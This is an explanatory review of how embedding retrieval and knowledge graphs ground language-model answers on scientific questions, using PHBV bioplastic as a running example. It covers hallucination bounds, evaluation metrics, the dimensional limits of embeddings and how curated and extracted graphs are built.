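# Knowledge graphs and embedding retrieval for grounding language-model answers in science, and their effect on factual accuracy

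## What it means to ground an answer, and how accuracy is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) grounds a language model's answers, meaning that it gives the model outside evidence to answer from. When someone asks a question, a search program goes through a collection of material, such as a few thousand scientific papers, and passes the relevant parts to the model along with the question. Without this evidence, the model has only what training left in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

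Two kinds of search are common. Embedding retrieval finds passages whose meaning is close to the question's. Graph retrieval searches a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between named concepts. Many papers call embedding retrieval "vector RAG" or just "RAG", and graph retrieval "GraphRAG". The last name is confusing because it also refers to a specific Microsoft method.

A polymer scientist might ask what to feed bacteria to get a PHBV plastic that melts at a lower temperature. PHBV is a biodegradable polyester that some bacteria store in their cells as a reserve of carbon and energy. Its chains mix two units, 3-hydroxybutyrate (3HB) and 3-hydroxyvalerate (3HV), in proportions that depend on the feed. *Recent Trends in the Production and Recovery of Bioplastics Using Polyhydroxyalkanoates Copolymers* (García, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tabulates cultures in which the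 bacterium *Salinivibrio* received glucose plus 2, 4, 6 or 8 grams per litre of propionate, the salt of a three-carbon acid. The share of 3HV units was 27.3%, 48.4%, 65.1% and 72.0%, respectively. *Metabolic Engineering Strategies for Enhanced Polyhydroxyalkanoate (PHA) Production in Cupriavidus necator* explains that the cell turns propionate into propionyl-CoA, which enzymes then use to build the precursor of the 3HV unit.

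The answer also requires a second fact, that more 3HV generally lowers the melting point. In *Synthesis of tunable copolymers of 3-hydroxybutyrate and 3-hydroxyvalerate by engineered Halomonas bluephagenesis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured melting points of 174.0 °C at 2% 3HV and 164.1 °C at 27%. A fermentation paper may contain only the propionate fact and a materials paper only the melting-point fact, so a person or system has to combine them. A question that requires combining facts in this way is called a multi-hop question.

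### Why models err on specialist questions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that this stage produces false statements even when the training text contains none. Their proof goes through an easier task, that of sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible statements that are false. Then

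err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_sort is the share of statements the sorter misjudges when half are valid and half are errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and errors, and δ is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. If the sorter cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones, the model must often get birthdays wrong.

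A sorter can tell true statements from fluent falsehoods by pattern or repetition. Spelling has patterns, and the capitals of countries are repeated often, but a fact that appears only once has neither. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate (here, the rate of fluent falsehoods) is roughly at least the share of training facts that occur exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Specialist science is full of such facts. For example, the 48.4% that *Salinivibrio* reached at 4 grams of propionate appears in a couple of papers and can't be predicted from general reading. The floor applies only to the pretrained model, and later training lowers the rate.

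*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests whether models abstain, or decline to answer, when asked about things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen invented 62,411 terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones from medicine, science, law and other areas, and discarded any that occurred in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. They tested 23 models on all or part of the set, and counted any information about a non-existent thing as a hallucination, in the sense of a false statement. On a subset of about a thousand invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain 6% of the time when asked whether the term existed, but 42% of the time when asked what it meant, a question that assumes the term exists.

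In practice people ask about real terms, so the comparison with rare real ones matters more. Across models and prompts, abstention on invented terms correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare existing terms and at only 0.31 with abstention on common ones. Further training on a field's own literature did not reliably reduce hallucination either. In the biomedical test, MedGemma hallucinated on 47% of questions, compared with 90% for its general-purpose parent, but BioMistral hallucinated on 76%, compared with 67% for its parent. Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial chatbots with web search abstain more readily on invented terms, probably because the search returns nothing. Rare real terms are harder because the search will usually return something.

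### Retrieval in four steps

The store of passages is built before anyone asks a question. *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes a system for questions about 3D printing with polymer composites, in which a program converts documents to plain text, cuts the text into overlapping passages and computes an embedding for each. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, made so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With three made-up numbers each, the PHBV question might be (0.8, 0.1, 0.6), a passage on propionate feeding (0.7, 0.2, 0.6) and a passage on corn prices (0.1, 0.9, 0.2).

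When a user asks a question, the program computes an embedding for it too and retrieves the k passages with the closest embeddings, where the designer chooses k. *Lit2Vec* (2026) does this with paragraphs from chemistry papers, and stores an identifier, title, authors and year with each paragraph so that the answer can cite it.

The third step adds the passages to the prompt, the text that the model receives. *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations* (Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) represents the prompt as P = {K, Q}, where K is some knowledge and Q is the question. Finally, the model writes an answer with its parameters unchanged. The designer has little control over how well the model uses K, or what happens when K conflicts with what the model learned in training. If K contains the propionate passage but nothing on melting points, the model must either fill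 in the missing half from its training or abstain.

### Triples, graphs and ontologies

Graph retrieval changes what goes into the store and how the search runs. The other two steps stay as they are. The unit of storage is the triple, one fact written as subject, relation, object. The PHBV question needs two of them:

- propionate, raises, 3HV content
- 3HV content, lowers, melting point

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, in which the concepts are nodes and the relations are labelled links. Suppose one triple links propionate to 3HV content and another links 3HV content to melting point. A search that starts at "melting point" and follows the links backwards reaches propionate through the shared node "3HV content", even if the two facts came from papers that never cite each other. This is the main attraction of graphs for multi-hop questions. The triples leave out the bacterium,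 the dose and the temperatures, and how much that matters depends on how the graph was built.

Few working systems use only a knowledge graph or only embedding retrieval. The graph retriever in *Enhancing Scientific Literature Chatbots with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) picks its starting nodes by embedding similarity and by keywords and their synonyms, then follows links to a set depth. Some of the success of a system described as graph-based may well come from embeddings.

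An ontology formally describes a field's concepts, their hierarchy and the rules that govern their relations. For PHBV, it might state that propionate and valerate are both 3HV precursors, that every 3HV precursor is a feed ingredient, and that adding any 3HV precursor to the feed raises 3HV content. It would contain no experimental measurements. A program could use these statements to infer that valerate is also a possible answer, even if nobody had stored that fact.

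Studies use "knowledge graph" to mean an ontology, a curated graph or an extracted graph, which differ greatly. A curated graph is built from databases that experts maintain; a polymer group, for example, might enter each strain, feed and melting point by hand. An extracted graph is built by software, now usually a language model, that pulls facts from text. A curated graph is likely to have gaps and out-of-date entries, and an extracted graph can also contain misreadings of correct papers. A graph described as using "expert knowledge" could be either curated or extracted. *From Literature to Lab* (2026), a study of perovskite solar cells, used expert knowledge to design the schema, meaning the types of thing the graph may hold, but its graph is extracted because GPT-4o filled it in from papers. Lavrinovics and colleagues say that any such graph is useful only if its triples are correct.

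### Kinds of error

The made-up answers below go wrong in different ways. The figures in the right-hand column come from the *Salinivibrio* cultures.

| Error | Made-up answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Feed them propiovalate." | The substance is an invention |
| Real fact, wrong relation | "Feed propionate, because it reduces 3HV content." | Propionate raises 3HV content |
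| Contradiction of the source | "At 8 g/L the plastic is 27% 3HV." | The supplied passage gives 72.0% |
| Omission | "Use 8 g/L, which gives the most 3HV." | Polymer output fell from 4.1 to 1.5 g/L between the lowest and highest dose |
| Answer where abstention was right | "That plastic melts at 152 °C." | The supplied passages contain no melting point for it |

The wrong-relation answer is an awkward one. A grader who checks only the recommended feed will mark it correct.

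Published studies classify errors differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) follows an established distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or instructions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) mention a related distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or external reality. Each of these errors is called a "hallucination" somewhere in the literature, so a hallucination rate, which usually excludes omissions, means little unless the reader knows which errors it counts.

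A response that abstains can still contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17% contained a false or invented claim about a related matter.

### Recall, accuracy and faithfulness

Recall measures the search and takes no account of the answer:

recall at k = needed pieces of evidence among the top k results ÷ all needed pieces of evidence

The PHBV question needs two pieces of evidence. If the top five results include the propionate passage but no melting-point passage, recall at 5 is 1/2. Some studies instead report the share of questions for which the search found everything needed, and this search scores 0 on that measure. The two measures differ most on multi-hop questions.

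Factual accuracy compares the answer with the world, or in practice with a reference answer or an expert's judgement:

accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

The reference answer can be incomplete or open to dispute, which the formula does not show. Li and colleagues raised the 3HV content with valerate, so "valerate" is a correct reply to the PHBV question, but automatic string matching will mark it wrong if the answer key lists only "propionate". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* makes the same point about exact matching in general, that a mismatch does not by itself show that the model hallucinated. Sometimes the key is open to dispute. *Development and Characterization of Electrospun Biopapers of Poly(3-hydroxybutyrate-co-3-hydroxyvalerate) Derived from Cheese Whey* reports two poorly defined melting peaks for fibres with 40% 3HV on first heating, at 67.7 °C and 139.3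 °C, and a single one at 80.6 °C for fibres with 60%. The melting point therefore rose by 13 °C or fell by 59 °C between the two compositions, depending on which of the two peaks at 40% is used.

Accuracy measured this way also gives no credit for abstaining. Suppose one system answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another answers 70, gets 58 right and declines the other 30. The first scores higher, 60% to 58%, despite making 40 errors to the other's 12. Kalai and colleagues found a real case of this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, which answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. They also had four frontier models answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed, which reduced both errors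 and accuracy.

They propose awarding 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error, and stating t in the question. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.5, the hypothetical guessing system still scores 60 points, while the cautious system scores 58 + 0.5 × 30 = 73. That ranking seems much more appropriate for a chemist about to spend a week on a fermentation run.

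Faithfulness compares the answer with the evidence in the prompt:

faithfulness = claims in the answer that the supplied evidence supports ÷ all claims in the answer

An answer can be completely faithful to its source and still be false. The review *In vivo and Post-synthesis Strategies to Enhance the Properties of PHB-Based Materials* states without qualification that the more 3HV a PHBV plastic contains, the lower its melting point. If a model is given that sentence and asked whether going from 8% to 15% 3HV will lower the melting point of the *Halomonas* plastic, it should answer yes, which scores 1 out of 1 for faithfulness. But Li and colleagues measured melting points of 163.0 °C for the 8% plastic and 166.2 °C for the 15% plastic, so against that reference the answer scores 0 out of 1 for accuracy. An answer can also be accurate but unfaithful, as when a model correctly replies "propionate"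 from memory although its prompt contains only irrelevant passages.

Some comparisons measure none of these things. *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025) tested graph-based systems on 70 researchers' questions and used a language model to pick the better answer on several criteria. The paper acknowledges that four of the criteria, including diversity and directness, do not assess accuracy. Automatic graders of this type also have faults, such as sensitivity to the order of the answers.

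### Same content or different content

When a study reports that a graph beat embedding retrieval, the result shows the effect of the graph's form only if both methods held the same content. Suppose a team loads a hand-checked polymer database into a graph and a thousand papers into an embedding index, and gets 80% accuracy from the graph and 60% from the index (these figures are also invented). The 20-point difference could come from the graph's form or from its cleaner facts, some of which may not appear in any of the papers.

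A team can separate the effect of the database's content from that of its graph structure by writing the triples out as plain sentences, embedding them and searching them by similarity. If accuracy rises to 80%, the content explains the gain and the team didn't need the graph. If it stays at 60%, the links and the search along them helped. The team can also extract a graph from the same thousand papers. This is a fairer test than comparing the database with the papers, but it is still imperfect. Extraction drops some facts and garbles others, so a graph may score lower because of extraction errors.

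The systems being compared must also use the same language model, the same questions and roughly the same amount of evidence in the prompt. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025), for example, used a single protocol for preparing the text, retrieving from it and generating answers. Many other studies compare their graph system only with the same model without retrieval. If accuracy rises from 45% to 70% in such a test, the evidence helped, but an embedding index over the same material might have done as well or better.

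## How embedding retrieval finds passages, and where it misses

An embedding index takes little work to build. In *MedDiscover*, Patel, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) built one from 100 papers on metabolic disorders, using parts typical of the method.

### From papers to a ranked list

Their passages are 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and overlap by 50, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage usually appears whole in the next. A long passage can keep a plastic's melting point together with the strain and feed used to make it, but a single embedding must then represent several topics. Shorter passages have more specific embeddings, but may leave out the plastic's name if it appeared two sentences earlier.

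The embeddings come from an encoder, a neural network trained on pairs of matching texts, such as questions and the passages that answer them, to give both texts in a pair similar embeddings. Encoding the passages in advance makes the search fast, but the encoder then has to compress each passage into a fixed list of numbers before the question is known, which causes many of the method's failures.

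The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results gives q · p. |q| is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for embeddings at right angles.

The passages and vectors below are made up. The three numbers in each vector roughly represent how much a text concerns PHBV, melting and feeding, although the numbers in a real embedding don't have such clear meanings.

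| Text | Vector | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| The PHBV question | (2, 2, 1) | |
| "More 3HV lowers the melting point of PHBV" | (3, 4, 0) | (6 + 8 + 0) ÷ (3 × 5) = 0.93 |
| "Propionate raised the 3HV share of the PHBV" | (3, 0, 4) | (6 + 0 + 4) ÷ (3 × 5) = 0.67 |

The answer needs both passages, but the feed passage ranks well below the other because it never mentions melting. Papers on PHBV often report a melting point, so passages that do could easily fill the top five places and limit recall at 5 to 1/2. A larger k would eventually bring in the feed passage, along with more irrelevant text. Patel and colleagues used the top three passages and saw the same kind of loss. Their system left out metabolites when the evidence on a disease was spread over several papers, and when asked about several diseases, it typically covered only the best-matching one.

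With 100 papers, a program can compare the question with every passage, as MedDiscover does. This becomes slow over millions of passages, so large systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search. A common method, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small worlds), links each embedding to some of its neighbours in advance. The search follows these links to embeddings closer and closer to the question's, and stops when no linked neighbour is closer. It examines a small fraction of the collection and occasionally misses a passage that an exhaustive search would find. The links record only closeness, so this network is not a knowledge graph.

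Many systems fetch more passages than they need and then rerank them. A reranker processes the question and a passage together, so its score can reflect how each word of the passage relates to the question. This is too slow to do for a whole collection, so the reranker scores only the passages returned by the first search and cannot recover any that search missed.

Designers often add a keyword search as well. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a contribution from each question word w that the passage contains:

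rarity(w) × f × (c + 1) ÷ (f + c × L)

Here f is the number of times w occurs in the passage, L rises with the passage's length, and c is a constant, often between 1.2 and 2. Rare words count for more, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With c at 1.5 and L at 1, ten occurrences count only about twice as much as one. A hybrid system merges the keyword ranking with the embedding ranking, for instance by scoring each passage 1 ÷ (60 + rank) in each list and adding the two scores. BM25 is excellent at finding passages that contain "propionate" when the question includes the word, but the PHBV question doesn't include it because "propionate" is the answer.

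### Better citations and longer answers

OpenScholar, built by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, uses passage retrieval without a knowledge graph. It retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers, writes an answer with citations and has the model evaluate its own output. *Nature* published the evaluation of OpenScholar in February 2026.

The clearest gain was in citations. According to UW-Madison Data Science's summary of the work, *OpenScholar*, GPT-4o invented citations 78–90% of the time, whereas OpenScholar cited about as accurately as human experts. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the first figure is weak evidence about current models. The gain came from copying references from retrieved records, which still gives a model far fewer chances to invent a paper, although it can cite a real paper for something the paper does not show.

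In the preprint *OpenScholar* (2024), 16 scientists compared the system's answers with 108 written by experts. They found OpenScholar's more helpful about 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the version, according to Nature Asia (2026). The figure for ChatGPT was 31%, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*. But length may account for much of the preference for OpenScholar, since its two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words and the human answers 424. The preprint attributes the preference mainly to breadth and depth of information.

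The gains in correctness were much smaller. Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026) reports gains of 6.1% over GPT-4o and 5.5% over PaperQA2. PaperQA2 also retrieves from the literature, so the 5.5% must come from something else, such as the larger store, the search itself or the self-evaluation step.

### Encoders trained on scientific text

General encoders learn mostly from everyday text, so one trained on scientific text might find better passages. Patel and colleagues tested this by comparing MedCPT, an encoder trained on searches of the biomedical literature database PubMed, with OpenAI's general-purpose Ada-002. GPT-4o wrote the answers in both cases. The table gives each encoder's average scores on 300 machine-written questions.

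| Measure | Ada-002 | MedCPT |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness | 0.968 | 0.980 |
| Faithfulness | 0.703 | 0.687 |
| Recall of needed passages | 0.743 | 0.722 |
| Precision (share of retrieved passages that are relevant) | 0.923 | 0.908 |

Only the difference in answer correctness is statistically significant, but it deserves little weight. Another model wrote the questions separately for each encoder, so the encoders were tested on different questions. Worse, the reference answers are identical to the responses in the evaluation files, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge, so a score close to 1 is almost guaranteed.

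Experts wrote a smaller set of questions, and on the 20 that every system answered, the differences between the encoders were modest and mostly not significant. Changing the model that wrote the answers had a much larger effect. With MedCPT as the retriever, answer correctness was 0.39 with GPT-4o and 0.75 with GPT-4.1-mini. The scientific encoder's clearest advantage is that its embeddings take half the storage, with 768 numbers each compared with 1,536 for Ada-002. This is only one comparison with one fairly old general encoder, and it gives no reason to expect a scientific encoder to improve accuracy much.

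### Why a needed passage ranks too low

Cutting a text into passages at fixed points can separate details that make sense only together. In a table of *Salinivibrio* cultures, for example, the propionate doses could end up in one passage and the 3HV shares in the next, so neither passage would show which dose gave which share. *ViroBioTree* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for viral proteins, where a cut can separate a binding domain from the annotation that explains it. Its system stores such items as labelled nodes in a tree instead. The tree did better than ordinary vector retrieval on questions about structure and conflicting evidence, but vector retrieval did as well or better on questions about protein function, for which the annotations contain plenty of text. The scores measure whether the system returned the right type of node, not whether the biology was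 correct.

Embedding retrieval can miss a passage when the fact linking it to the question does not resemble the question. The feed passage in the made-up example has this problem because the 3HV content, which connects propionate to melting, is not in the question. BRIGHT, a set of test questions that require reasoning, has many such cases because its evidence often shares few keywords with the question. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained two encoders further on part of BRIGHT and tested them on the rest. Average recall was 0.957 and 0.982 on the training questions but only 0.148 and 0.245 on the held-out ones. The encoders had learned the particular pairs they were trained on, but very little about how to find evidence that looks different from the question.

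Encoders tend to place names close together when they share most of their letters and appear in the same papers, as 3-hydroxybutyrate and 3-hydroxyvalerate do. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured an angle of 33° (a cosine of 0.84) between "black tea" and "iced tea", so a question about one will readily retrieve passages about the other. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) identifies "blind spots", entities that off-the-shelf retrievers repeatedly miss, and shows that a lightweight classifier can predict them.

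Embedding retrieval can miss a negation or a difference in numbers, because adding a "not" or changing a digit may barely change the embedding. "Propionate lowered the melting point" and "propionate did not lower the melting point" cover the same subject in nearly the same words, as do two sentences that give a 3HV share of 27.3% and 72.0%. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) attributes the loss of exact wording to compressing text of any length into a fixed-size vector. This does little harm if both passages reach the model, which can use the "not" to tell them apart, but it does real harm when only the wrong passage is among the top k results. BM25 can match "72.0" exactly, but it is no better at negation.

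**Crowding.** As a collection grows, more irrelevant passages score highly by chance. S and colleagues added a million general web passages to SciFact, a test built on scientific claims, and recall at 10 dropped by roughly 20% although the needed passages were still there. They found that the scores of irrelevant texts roughly follow a bell curve, so the risk depends on

G = (average score of relevant texts − average score of irrelevant texts) ÷ spread of the irrelevant scores

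If G is 4, an irrelevant passage has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of outscoring a typical relevant one. A collection of 10,000 passages would contain 0.3 such irrelevant passages on average, and a collection of a million would contain about 32, more than enough to fill the top ten results. Recall also fell on a large polymer collection, as a later section describes. In a simplified model, S and colleagues show that crowding gets worse as documents list more items, which is a reason to keep passages short.

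### Whether the number of dimensions is the limit

The deeper cause of all these failures might be that each embedding has a fixed number of dimensions, meaning numbers in its list. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limits which sets of documents a search can return together.

Take n documents and consider every possible group of k. To return a particular group, the search needs a question vector that scores each member higher than every document outside the group, by some gap 2γ. Weller and colleagues show that the question vectors for two different groups must lie at least 2γ apart. Only so many points can be that far apart on a sphere in d dimensions, so

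C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups. With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, returning every possible pair takes at least 12 dimensions, every group of 100 takes 425, and every group of 1,000 takes 3,296. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096.

The real requirement is higher than these minimums. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, with no language involved, they needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 documents, while the formula requires only 4. Extrapolating from such trials, they estimate that 4,096 dimensions could handle all pairs from about 250 million documents, which is far more than a few thousand papers.

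Their LIMIT test was meant to show the problem in plain language. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing just under 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two profiles answer each query. All the answers come from the same 46 profiles, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. The results, with each embedding model at its full size, were dismal:

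| Retriever | Recall at 2 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors per text) | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GritLM | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| E5-Mistral | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 0.4% | 3.3% |

Keyword search has an advantage here because the query and the profile use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in a 46-profile version with synonyms, BM25's score dropped by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%, which put BM25 below most of the embedding models. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them in one prompt with the 46 original profiles, while the best embedding model found 54.3% of the answers in its top two. The task is therefore easy for a model that processes the query and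 the profiles together.

Several replies dispute that dimension explains these scores. S and colleagues point out that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT. They number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and represent document j by the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). A question vector holds the coefficients of a degree-four polynomial, so its score with document j is the polynomial's value at j. Such a polynomial can be positive at any two whole numbers and negative at all the others. In general, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for k relevant documents, however large the collection.

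The weakness of this construction is that the gaps between scores can be tiny. Weller and colleagues object that it requires infinite precision in general, so they require a gap in their own proof. But Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the number of dimensions needed for nearly the largest possible gap grows only with k × log n, so squaring the number of documents only doubles it. Weller and colleagues fitted the 46-profile version into 12 dimensions, and models with thousands of dimensions still failed it, so dimension cannot be the main reason for the LIMIT scores.

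Encoders may also do poorly on LIMIT because its long lists of unrelated likes differ from most of the text they learn from. Weller and colleagues rejected this explanation after they trained an encoder on similar examples with different likes and recall at 10 reached only 2.8%. S and colleagues trained on part of LIMIT itself and raised recall at 10 from about 1% to 40%. Some of that gain may be an artefact, because the same 46 profiles supply all the answers. An encoder could learn to rank those 46 first, and ordering them at random would then give a recall at 10 of 22%. The training also reduced recall at 100 on MS MARCO, a general web-search test, from 63% to 38%. When S and colleagues instead replaced the likes with dissimilar single-token nouns, recall at 10 rose only from about 1% to 3%.

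Wikum and colleagues attribute the problem to how the question is encoded. For 20 data sets, they kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known answers to calculate a good vector for each question. Recall with these vectors was above 95% on nearly every data set, while actual encoders rarely exceeded 50%, even after further training. So the document embeddings usually allow the right passages to rank highest, but the encoder gives the question a poor vector. They also construct an artificial task for which a small, perfect encoder exists, yet any learner that relies on aggregate statistics of the training data would need exponentially many such statistics to beat chance. They accept that a better training method might narrow the gap on real data.

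Giving each token its own vector avoids part of the problem, because a rare name no longer has to share one vector with everything else in the passage. To score a passage, the system finds the best match in it for each token of the question and adds up the match scores. In experiments by S and colleagues, further training raised such a model's recall at 10 on LIMIT from 40% to 98%, with a loss of only about 1% on MS MARCO. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some collections a single vector per text would have to be exponentially large to rank the documents correctly, while a set of vectors of manageable total size would be enough. Storing several vectors per text makes the index larger and the search slower.

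The right repair depends on why the search failed. VentureBeat reported advice from the LIMIT team that a search which keeps finding only one of several needed documents has hit the geometric limit. The hypothetical PHBV search has that symptom, but its embedding has more than enough dimensions to retrieve any pair from a few thousand papers, so a longer one would probably not help. The search misses the feed passage because the question's embedding is too close to the melting-point passages. A second search for "3HV", a term in the first passage, might well find it, and so might following a stored link between the two facts.

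## How a scientific knowledge graph is built, and what is lost in building it

A search can follow a link from melting point to propionate only if someone has stored it. The links in curated graphs come from databases, and those in extracted graphs come from papers.

### Two curated graphs

PrimeKG covers diseases, drugs and the biology that connects them. Chandak, Huang and Zitnik built it from 20 sources downloaded between March and June 2021 (*Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, 2023). They chose one naming system for each type of node, such as DrugBank's identifiers for drugs, and translated every record into it. Then they removed duplicates and the few nodes with no connection to the rest. The graph has 129,375 nodes of ten types and about 4.05 million links of 30 types.

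Most of those links are of little use to a doctor choosing a drug. About 38% record that a protein is present in a tissue, and 33% join two drugs that interact. Only 0.2% join a drug to a disease it is meant to treat.

SPOKE, from the University of California, San Francisco, is larger. In *The scalable precision medicine open knowledge engine (SPOKE)*, Morris, Soman and colleagues (2023) report 27 million nodes and 53 million links from 41 databases, although about 92% of the nodes are proteins. Each week, scripts download every source, check that it is complete and rebuild the graph from scratch. Morris and colleagues count 10,932 diseases in SPOKE, so PrimeKG's 17,080 is about 1.6 times as many. Chandak and colleagues, citing a 2017 paper, credit SPOKE with only 137 diseases and say that PrimeKG improves coverage by one to two orders of magnitude.

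*An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, which uses SPOKE, says that every link in the graph comes from a documented source and not from automated extraction of the literature. This is not quite true of the 2023 version of SPOKE, whose "resembles" links between diseases came from counting how often two disease names appeared in the same PubMed records.

Neither graph can be used to answer the PHBV question, because neither has a node type for plastics or melting points. SPOKE imports the metabolic reactions of bacteria, so it may well contain the step from propionate to propionyl-CoA, but it doesn't link that step to a melting point. A later section covers a graph built for polymers.

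### How a curated graph goes out of date

A new finding reaches a curated graph only after curators add it to a database and the graph's builders download that database again. SPOKE's weekly rebuild shortens only the wait for the download. PrimeKG comes with instructions for rebuilding it, but *Biomedical Knowledge Composition* (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) lists the released version as a static snapshot from 2022, and its sources date from 2021.

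A test by Chandak and colleagues happens to show the effect. In the year after they assembled PrimeKG, the US drug regulator approved new uses for 11 drugs that the graph already contained. Only one of the 11 was linked directly to the disease it was newly approved for. The other ten were two or three links away, and eight of them were significantly closer to their diseases than to randomly chosen ones. A short path like this might give a researcher an idea for a new treatment, but it can't support an answer that the drug is approved for that disease.

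Radwan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeKG-CL*, measured the change on a larger scale by rebuilding PrimeKG with data from July 2023. Of the 8.1 million links in the 2021 version (counting both directions of each link), 889,012 (11%) had disappeared, while 5.83 million new links were added. Some of the lost links were retracted associations between genes and diseases, and others disappeared because hierarchies were reorganised. Partly because of restrictive licences, they could re-query only nine databases and kept the old data from DrugBank and several others. A full update would probably have changed more, especially for drugs.

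Users have little way to tell which links in a graph are old. *ChronoMedKG* (2026) points out that none of PrimeKG's links has an evidence date, so a clinician who looks up corticosteroids for Duchenne muscular dystrophy cannot tell a 1995 consensus from a 2024 guideline. ChronoMedKG attaches a dated publication to 98.9% of its validated triples, and about a quarter of them cite evidence more than 20 years old. Graphs that language models extract from papers could easily keep each paper's publication date, but according to *MedKGent* (2025), most are built as if the medical literature were static.

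### From two sentences to two triples

The two sentences below are made up, but their figures come from the *Salinivibrio* and *Halomonas* experiments described earlier.

- "In *Salinivibrio*, increasing propionate from 2 to 4 g/L raised the 3-hydroxyvalerate share of PHBV from 27.3% to 48.4%."
- "In P(3HB-co-3HV) from *Halomonas*, increasing the HV fraction from 2% to 27% lowered the melting point from 174.0 to 164.1 °C."

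An extraction program passes each sentence, usually as part of a longer passage, to a language model with instructions to list the entities. From the first sentence the model should return *Salinivibrio*, propionate, 3-hydroxyvalerate share and PHBV. Next it looks for relations between the entities and writes them as triples:

- propionate, raises, 3-hydroxyvalerate share
- HV fraction, lowers, melting point

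The program then merges different names for the same thing, attaches an identifier for the source passage to each triple, and stores the result. Without the identifier, nobody can trace a doubtful triple back to the sentence it came from.

Errors can enter at the first step. Khrouf, Fillastre and Correia (2026), in *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG*, describe how language models leave out entities and lose track of what pronouns refer to. If the second sentence began "It lowered the melting point", the graph could contain a node called "it". Models also turn tentative claims into definite ones, so that "may lower" becomes "lowers". For PHBV that would hide a complication, because Li and colleagues measured a higher melting point at 15% 3HV than at 8%.

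Khrouf and colleagues tried to fix this with a better prompt. They instructed the model to replace pronouns with names, extract the facts from each passage three times within one response, and combine the three lists. They say the repetition also filters out wrong or speculative relations. But their method keeps every fact that appears in any list, so although it can recover omitted facts, it has no obvious way to remove wrong ones.

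The new prompt had little effect on the answers. A language model graded correctness from 0 to 10, and the average rose from 9.64 to 9.75 on questions about novels, from 9.43 to 9.45 on computer science textbooks and from 8.48 to 8.68 on merger agreements. One likely reason is that the system retrieves the original passages as well as the extracted facts, so the answering model can often still find a fact in the text if it is missing from the graph.

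### Merging too little and merging too much

The program can answer the PHBV question from the two triples only if it recognises that "3-hydroxyvalerate share" and "HV fraction" mean the same thing. Otherwise a search that starts at melting point stops at "HV fraction" and never reaches propionate. Kokash and colleagues call this error a false split. In their example, breast cancer has a different name in each of four medical vocabularies. Without merging, it becomes four nodes, and a search for drugs linked to one misses the drugs linked to the other three.

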